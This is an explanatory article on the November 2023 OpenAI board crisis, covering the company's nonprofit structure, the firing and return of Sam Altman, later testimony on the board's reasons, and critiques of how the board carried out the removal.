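# What the AI safety community learned from the OpenAI board crisis

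## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. EA had funded and staffed much of the early work on AI safety, so the outcome mattered a great deal to the AI safety community, the researchers, funders, advocates and forum writers who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Members of that community have disagreed ever since about whether the board blundered or was bound to lose, whether it still makes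 sense to seek influence inside AI companies, and how much law, whistleblowing, employee organising and public pressure can achieve.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, which they called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, which for the first round of investors was 100 times their money. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first,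 "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit business. A holding company owned by the nonprofit, employees and investors held most of that business, and Microsoft held a minority interest. Microsoft was the largest outside backer, with $13 billion invested over three deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, and so had no vote on who ran the company. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by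 written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

OpenAI changed this 2023 arrangement in October 2025, according to its *Our structure*. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

### The 2017 grant and the inside strategy

People worried about AI risk had a place on OpenAI's board before the for-profit company existed. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to EA, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. The grant came with a board seat, which went to Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. He was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research,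 and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from the partnership, and less from the work it funded. It wanted to be closely involved with an industry lab that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped the association would make safety research more respectable and open up careers in it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality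 basic research.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later helped found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The grant is an early and unusually well documented case of the inside strategy of trying to make AI companies safer by funding them, sitting on their boards, working for them or advising their leaders. The deal explicitly included money and a board seat. Staff and relationships also mattered, since the foundation's advisers worked at the lab and Karnofsky's weekly visits gave him access to its leadership. An outside strategy instead uses law, courts, elections, the press and public campaigns.

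It is hard to tell what difference Karnofsky's board seat made. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one respondent who had discussed the history with him wrote that he had kept raising safety and governance concerns with OpenAI's leaders and encouraged them to spend time on them. The respondent saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the $30 million grant. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise its next round of money, and create the for-profit company, somewhat sooner. Another commenter objected that frontier research depends partly on luck, so the grant bought extra attempts at an impressive result and raised the odds of success at least a little.

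### The six directors

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Karnofsky later gave up his seat and invited Toner to take it, and OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September. During 2023 three more directors left: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody had replaced them by November, so the board had six members.

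Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre.

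Toner and McCauley had the closest ties to EA. According to Georgetown University's staff profile, *Helen Toner*, Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and CSET had started with a $55 million grant from the same foundation. McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, was also on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several EA organisations. D'Angelo's connection was looser. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and he was a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Sutskever came to AI safety as a scientist and helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep extremely powerful AI under control.

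### The five days

Much of what outsiders know about the firing comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company and its leaders, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Sutskever had testified under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had thought about removing Altman at least a year before the firing, but did not consider it feasible until departures in 2023 left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then talked with the three independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent only them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

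The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to fire Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. According to Brockman, as Fortune (2023) reported, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon on Friday, November 17, where the board told him he was fired. Brockman heard within half an hour, in a separate call. The directors removed him as chairman but wanted him to stay on as an employee. In a statement posted the same day (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive, effective immediately, and promised a formal search for a successor.

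Microsoft had received little notice of the firing. Brockman and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned within hours. At an all-hands meeting, employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a coup or a hostile takeover, and he denied it. McCauley testified in 2026 that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

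On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, had begun working for Altman's return. The press reported that day that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but a deadline passed without a deal. While he was out, Altman texted Murati asking whether things were "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange came out at the trial and, according to Fortune (2026), inspired countless memes.

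Much later, Sutskever's deposition revealed two other conversations from those days. He testified that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which company had initiated it. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more open to it. The talks were extremely brief, and he recalled that they ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. In the other conversation, a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, though he thought at the time that it "definitely" would not be.

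Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acting as mediator. Murati and other executives were pushing for a new board, and she planned to rehire both men. That night the directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and all four told staff in a signed memo that the board "firmly stands by its decision". Shear promised an independent investigation into the events that had led to his appointment. He also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Microsoft responded by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new AI research unit.

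By Monday morning, November 20, a letter was circulating among the staff that said the directors had "undermined our mission and company". The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The usual figure is 745 signatures out of about 770 employees, or 97 percent, but counts vary with the time of day. About 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and the total was 747 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The staff had a financial stake as well as loyalties, since a pending share sale valued the company at about $86 billion.

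Sutskever also signed the letter. He had come under growing pressure from colleagues over the weekend, and on Monday morning he publicly apologised for his part in the firing. He did not say whether he would leave the board. At the trial, he said he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Sutskever's change of side left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors still behind Altman's removal. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that on Monday the three were still prepared to test whether employees would really quit. By then they were also under pressure from outside the company. Venture investors were exploring legal action, and one of them, Vinod Khosla, called on Shear to resign after less than a day in the job. Some customers were making enquiries at two rivals, Anthropic and Cohere. Marc Benioff, the chief executive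 of Salesforce, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. Nadella said he would back Altman whether he ended up at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday, November 22. The old board, including Sutskever, voted for his return. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

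In messages that OpenAI later published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees or customers, and Taylor confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Murati returned as chief technology officer. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to run the investigation, which ended in March 2024 and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board, and three new directors joined it.

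## Why did the directors say they fired Altman?

When the board fired Altman in November 2023, the only reason it gave the public was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it gave no examples. The evidence came out later, through a law firm's review and a podcast in 2024, a deposition in 2025 and a trial in 2026. People who drew lessons from the crisis in its first weeks had almost none of this evidence.

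### The near silence of 2023

OpenAI's own executives learned little more than the public. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Without a full explanation, rumours spread. On the day Altman returned, news reports linked his firing to Q*, an internal project on mathematical reasoning whose risks staff had reportedly raised with the board. The directors later gave other reasons.

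Over the following weeks, reporters learned more from anonymous sources. They reported that Toner had published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and that Altman told her it had harmed the company, then approached other directors about removing her. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 forum post, compares three press accounts of what followed. The New York Times reported that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal wrote more cautiously that he had left one director with a misleading perception of another's view. The New Yorker reported that some directors felt he had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal.

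Sutskever later testified that he had found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish such an article, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. So Altman had support from at least one of the directors who later fired him. This narrows the accusation to the claim that Altman misreported other directors' views, above all McCauley's.

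### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately recounted its reasons. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found the board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But the firm also found that the board had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

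WilmerHale's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board was free to fire him but not obliged to. That could be true whether or not he had misled the directors. The firm also listed things that had not prompted the decision: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list does not include what Altman told the directors. The published text does not support either the readers who took the firm's phrase "loss of trust" as a polite way of saying he had lied or those who took the summary as an exoneration.

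Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had given few specifics and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. The forum writer who compared the press versions thought this secrecy was normal for an internal investigation, and found it ironic that people had criticised the old board for the same lack of detail. But the writer also expected the new board to word its summary to suit its own aims. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

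### Toner's account and the reply

Toner and McCauley defended the firing in an Economist article in May 2024. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they stood by the decision and argued that later events were a bad sign for OpenAI's self-governance. Two days after the article, Toner gave examples on The TED AI Show's podcast episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board.

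Toner's most quoted example was that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman answered that OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about plans for releasing models. The forum writer accepted Toner's claim but doubted that it showed misconduct. It would be misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and nobody has published one.

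She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that it had always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment in the fund. This doesn't explain why the directors had to find out about his ownership for themselves. The company announced in April 2024 that he no longer owned the fund.

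Toner's third example was the most serious for people worried about AI risk. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details of what he had told them or when. She also repeated the accusation that he had lied to directors to get her off the board, and said this happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. She said two executives had also come to the board with complaints of "psychological abuse" and screenshots of Altman being manipulative.

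Toner conceded that Altman could always find an innocent explanation for any single incident. She argued that after years of such incidents, the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. Her argument is hard to refute because an innocent explanation for one incident, such as ChatGPT's release, does little to weaken it. Outsiders would also find it hard to test, because she said she could not share all the examples.

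Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. Taylor and Summers answered her and McCauley in the Economist a few days after the podcast. They wrote that both women had given ample input to WilmerHale, and that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They also repeated that ChatGPT ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is evidence of how he treated the new board, but it has little bearing on what he had told the old one.

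### Sutskever's memo

Until October 2025, the public had heard mainly from Toner and unnamed sources. Sutskever's deposition in Musk's lawsuit added the account of a second director who had voted for the firing. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that he had written on the first page of his memo that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He had thought firing Altman was the right response. He had kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

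Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked Sutskever about his sources, and much of the memo turned out to be second-hand. He had written that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. Murati was also his source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. He told Eddy that it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman about it.

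The part of the memo closest to safety had the same weakness. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about sending the GPT-4 Turbo model through that review, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he realised that he had never known whether Altman supported or opposed it. He had suggested people for the directors to interview in the memo, but he did not recall discussing the interviews with the directors.

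Sutskever did have some first-hand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. He still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little financial reason to hurt the company, although he had also founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

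Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for an investigation of Altman that the New Yorker published in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board from internal messages, documents and photos. It included claims that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the reporters also drew on memos by Dario Amodei and wrote of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

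The two page counts probably describe overlapping material. Sutskever confirmed under oath, with his memo on Altman in front of him as an exhibit, that it ran to 52 pages, so that figure is more reliable for the memo alone. The New Yorker's larger figure may include a separate memo critical of Brockman, which Sutskever also sent to the directors and which Musk's lawyers had not obtained by the time of the deposition. Either way, the dossier and the memo should not count as two independent bodies of evidence.

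### The testimony of 2026

The jury in Oakland had to decide Musk's claims about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The question of whether the firing was justified came up because Musk's lawyers were attacking Altman's credibility. Jurors heard recorded depositions from Toner, McCauley and Murati, and Sutskever testified in person.

Toner testified that the firing had "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. She also said that two members of his inner management team had raised concerns about his management with the directors, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

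McCauley, who had said almost nothing in public before, gave much the same account. She testified that the board had "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the directors. She described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

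Murati's testimony doesn't clearly support either side. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*). Sutskever had heard the claim second-hand, but Murati gave a first-hand account under oath. She also said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she testified that her complaint was about the chaos he created and had nothing to do with safety.

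According to the radio station WEVE, Sutskever confirmed his memo and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. That goes further than his deposition, in which he said only that he had considered Altman's removal for that long.

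Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, supported Toner's complaint about it. She said the entire board had raised concerns that it was released without any communication to the directors. She had also felt uneasy about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy startup in which Altman and Brockman had invested, though both had disclosed their investments. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Toner now said she first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. This differs slightly from the story about Twitter, but both could be true.

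When Altman testified on May 12, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He said he had fully disclosed his business conflicts of interest and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate, and he confirmed that he held an indirect interest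 in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

### Which claims hold up

Four people testified under oath that Altman had been dishonest, but their evidence overlaps. Toner called Sutskever's approach to her a starting point for the decision, and Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. Much of the case therefore came from one executive. Murati now runs a competing company, but she had pushed for Altman's return, so she had no obvious reason to make the firing look justified. All four also described their own dealings with Altman.

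| Claim | Who supports it | Altman's or OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told colleagues untrue or contradictory things | Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, under oath | He disagrees and speaks of miscommunication |
| He resisted the board's oversight | Toner and McCauley, under oath | He speaks of a breakdown in trust |
| The board had no notice of ChatGPT's release | Toner in public; Zilis, under oath | He has not denied it, but says nobody expected the release to matter |
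| He falsely told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati, under oath; Sutskever only repeats her account | He disagrees with her testimony in general terms |
| He misreported directors' views to get Toner off the board | Toner in public; unnamed people in the press | He disagrees with her recollection |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the startup fund | Toner | OpenAI confirms that he owned it and denies that he had a financial interest |
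| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner, without details | He disagrees with her recollection |

The dispute was mostly about honesty. Lightcap and Shear said in 2023 that safety was not the reason, WilmerHale agreed, and no director has publicly named a model that was too dangerous to release. The connection to safety was whether the board could rely on what Altman told it. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they had meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner and McCauley's case therefore never depended on believing that a product was unsafe, although Taylor and Summers treated the absence of a safety concern as a point against them.

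The allegedly skipped safety review is the episode that most closely connects concerns about Altman's honesty with concerns about safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about it as a paid expert for Musk's side. He was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He said a nonprofit board could not accept that, even if the model later proved safe. But his opinion depends on the assumption, and Murati's testimony supports only the part about what Altman told her. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, could not say whether the review took place.

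## Did the board fail in execution?

On the Monday of the crisis, before the outcome was known, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023) called the attempt to remove Altman "insufficiently considered and planned and massively botched". Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and takes its dangers very seriously, so the board might have expected his support. He argued that if the directors had good reasons, they needed to share them. Critics within EA went further that weekend, calling the board's conduct grossly unprofessional and its public statement close to defamation, and complaining that the directors had not thought even two steps ahead.

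The execution critique is the view that the board could have succeeded had it acted more competently. The rival premise critique is that no board in that position could have held out against staff, investors and partners. People who make the execution critique usually list the same errors. The board gave no real public explanation, barely warned Microsoft and did not prepare the staff. It also had no settled successor, no communications plan and an interim chief who had not committed herself. The votes are a good place to start in judging how much these errors mattered, because the board had enough of them and still lost.

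### The votes

With six directors on the board, firing Altman took four votes. Altman and Brockman were never going to vote for it, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever. The board was small partly because its members couldn't agree on new directors. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, highlighted press reporting that they had fought for over a year about matters including who should replace departed directors.

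If Toner had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining board seats and could have appointed whomever they liked. Sutskever had at one point supported her removal, so the independent directors had reason to think that their chance to act might not last.

Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained and three made a majority. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had the votes to run OpenAI after Sutskever changed sides on Monday. The rules did not require them to take Altman back. Under the bylaws, they could have kept Shear as chief executive, appointed new directors or removed Sutskever.

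But if one of the three had given way, the board would have split two to two, and D'Angelo was already looking for a compromise on Sunday. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work.

The directors kept their formal power under the bylaws but lost the effective power to carry out their decisions and make them last. Employees could resign, Microsoft could hire them, and Shear could leave, all without a board vote. Mowshowitz wrote after the deal that even Shear had been unable to get a full explanation from the directors, and that his threat to quit if he didn't get one did much to bring about the compromise.

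Better boardroom procedure after Friday would not have saved the board. The only errors that could have mattered were those that lost the board the cooperation of people it could not command.

Some readers of Mowshowitz's analysis suggested that the four directors could have used their votes less drastically, by filling the empty seats first or by removing Altman from the board but keeping him as chief executive. A larger board could have survived one defection. Other readers answered that Altman would have kept trying to gain control, and that the four were never a stable bloc. The second point is hard to answer, since Sutskever's support for the firing lasted only four days after he signed. But the four might have agreed on new directors quickly if they'd had candidates ready, and there is no sign that they had any.

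### Microsoft and the staff

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night. Mowshowitz wrote that Microsoft got one minute of warning on Friday.

Other directors shared Sutskever's fear of what Altman would do if he heard of the plan. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. The fear was reasonable, because they had a majority of one and a single conversation between Altman and Sutskever might have ended the attempt.

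More notice would probably not have won Nadella over, and it would have given him time to warn Altman. The board needed Microsoft to promise not to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable, and they wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. The board may have had some room to bargain, since Nadella said publicly on Monday that he looked forward to working with Shear. Still, Microsoft had little reason to limit its own hiring for directors who would not explain themselves.

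The board misjudged the staff more badly. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", although he had worked with them for eight years and was the only one of the four directors who saw them every day. The directors could not have briefed 770 people in secret, but they could have explained their case to the senior executives on Friday afternoon, when secrecy no longer served any purpose. Lightcap and Kwon, whom the board might have tried to persuade, were listed second and third on the staff letter. Jan Leike also said publicly that the board should resign, even though he and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, the team most concerned with the dangers of powerful AI.

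### Murati and the interim job

Murati looked like the natural choice for interim chief executive because she ran research, product and safety, the staff knew her, and she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. The board announced that it had "the utmost confidence" in her, but by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back.

Toner blamed Murati for much of this. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she didn't want to serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had this backwards, because the staff would take their lead from Murati. Toner said Murati was watching to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also called Murati "remarkably passive" and said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing.

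Murati blamed the board. In testimony reported by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she said that the directors had not followed a process people could trust and had not been open about why they were firing Altman. In June 2026 she told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that she still stood by the feedback she had given the board at its request (*Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*, 2026). She said that she then accepted the interim job, and acted to save the company when she realised it might fall apart. She also said there "wasn't any transition plan" and that, with hindsight, she would have stopped to ask about one. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, she would also have pushed harder for information.

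There is good evidence that Murati wanted Altman to manage better rather than leave. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about his leadership and apparently gave it to him directly. She complained of constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to do everything at once. Answering the board's questions about Altman did not mean she had agreed to help remove him.

But Murati was less open with her colleagues than she wanted the board to be, and did not tell them about her part in the case. Fortune (2024) reported that she denied having complained to the board about Altman's management, which is hard to reconcile with her later statement that she stood by her feedback. Perhaps she meant that the board had come to her. "Passive" also understates what she did that weekend. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours from Sunday evening, mostly about whether he could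 return, and she told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Her signature was first on the staff letter.

Toner was probably right that Murati's support mattered more to the board than anyone else's. That is also a reason to criticise the directors, who waited until the night before to find out whether they had it. The usual argument for secrecy was weaker in her case because she already knew most of the complaints. If they had asked her a week earlier, she might have refused or told Altman, but she might also have agreed to support them on conditions the board could have met, such as a written explanation for the staff. A firm commitment from her would probably have changed more than any other alternative.

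Chang also asked Murati what would have happened if she had not acted as she did. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," Murati answered. According to ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, she said that the company would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back. Her answer was about her own actions, but they were aimed at his return, so the two versions mean nearly the same thing.

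Her testimony was similar. "I was concerned about the company completely blowing up," she said, as Khaleej Times reported. She knew the staff far better than the directors did, so her fear deserves weight. But the danger she described came largely from the threat of mass resignation, which she helped to lead. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Her judgement is evidence of how bad things looked once the executives had turned against the board, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if she had backed the directors on Friday.

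### The successor and the message

The board had no permanent successor ready on Friday, which is common, since boards often name an interim chief and then search for a permanent one. This became a blunder only when Murati changed sides and the directors had to find someone within hours. Mowshowitz wrote that Shear was their third choice, after Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. The employees then cited the second change of leader in three days as another argument against the board.

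A successor who was ready on Friday would have given staff and customers someone to deal with, and might have cut short the weekend's talks about Altman's return. But one more person would have known the secret. Any serious candidate would also have asked why the board was removing Altman, which would at least have forced the directors to explain their reasons in a way that could persuade an outsider.

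The lack of a communications plan is harder to defend. Once the board had announced the firing, it no longer needed to preserve surprise, yet it said almost nothing and left others to explain the firing. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, complained that official explanations were multiplying while the central question was still as confusing as it had been on Friday. The board's statement was about candour, but Sutskever told staff that the board was doing its duty to make sure AGI benefits everyone, which sounded like a dispute over safety. Lightcap and Shear then said that safety was not the reason.

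Meanwhile, hundreds of employees backed Altman with a simple message, posting hearts and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The board could easily have appointed a spokesperson and agreed on a page of answers. This might have kept some employees undecided for longer, though it would not have settled the matter.

### If the board had published its evidence

The most common criticism is that the directors should have published their evidence at once. They had three likely reasons not to. First, publishing the screenshots in Sutskever's memo would have exposed Murati. Second, the directors faced legal risk. The press reported that the weekend talks stalled partly over whether they would clear Altman of wrongdoing, which could have been legally dangerous for them after Friday's statement. Third, Mowshowitz suggested that the board had many small examples and no decisive one, and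 that people tend to judge such a list by its weakest item.

The first reason explains why the board withheld the memo, but not why it gave no examples at all. The directors could have mentioned Altman's ownership of the startup fund, which OpenAI later confirmed, without exposing anyone. They may also have had a stronger example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This example was short and specific, and the committee's members could have confirmed or denied it. It also concerned safety, which many employees and outsiders most wanted to know about.

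Knowing the case against Altman was clearly not enough to make someone support the board, so explaining it might not have worked. Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence best, and both signed the letter demanding his return. Overnight on Sunday, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and she went on working for him.

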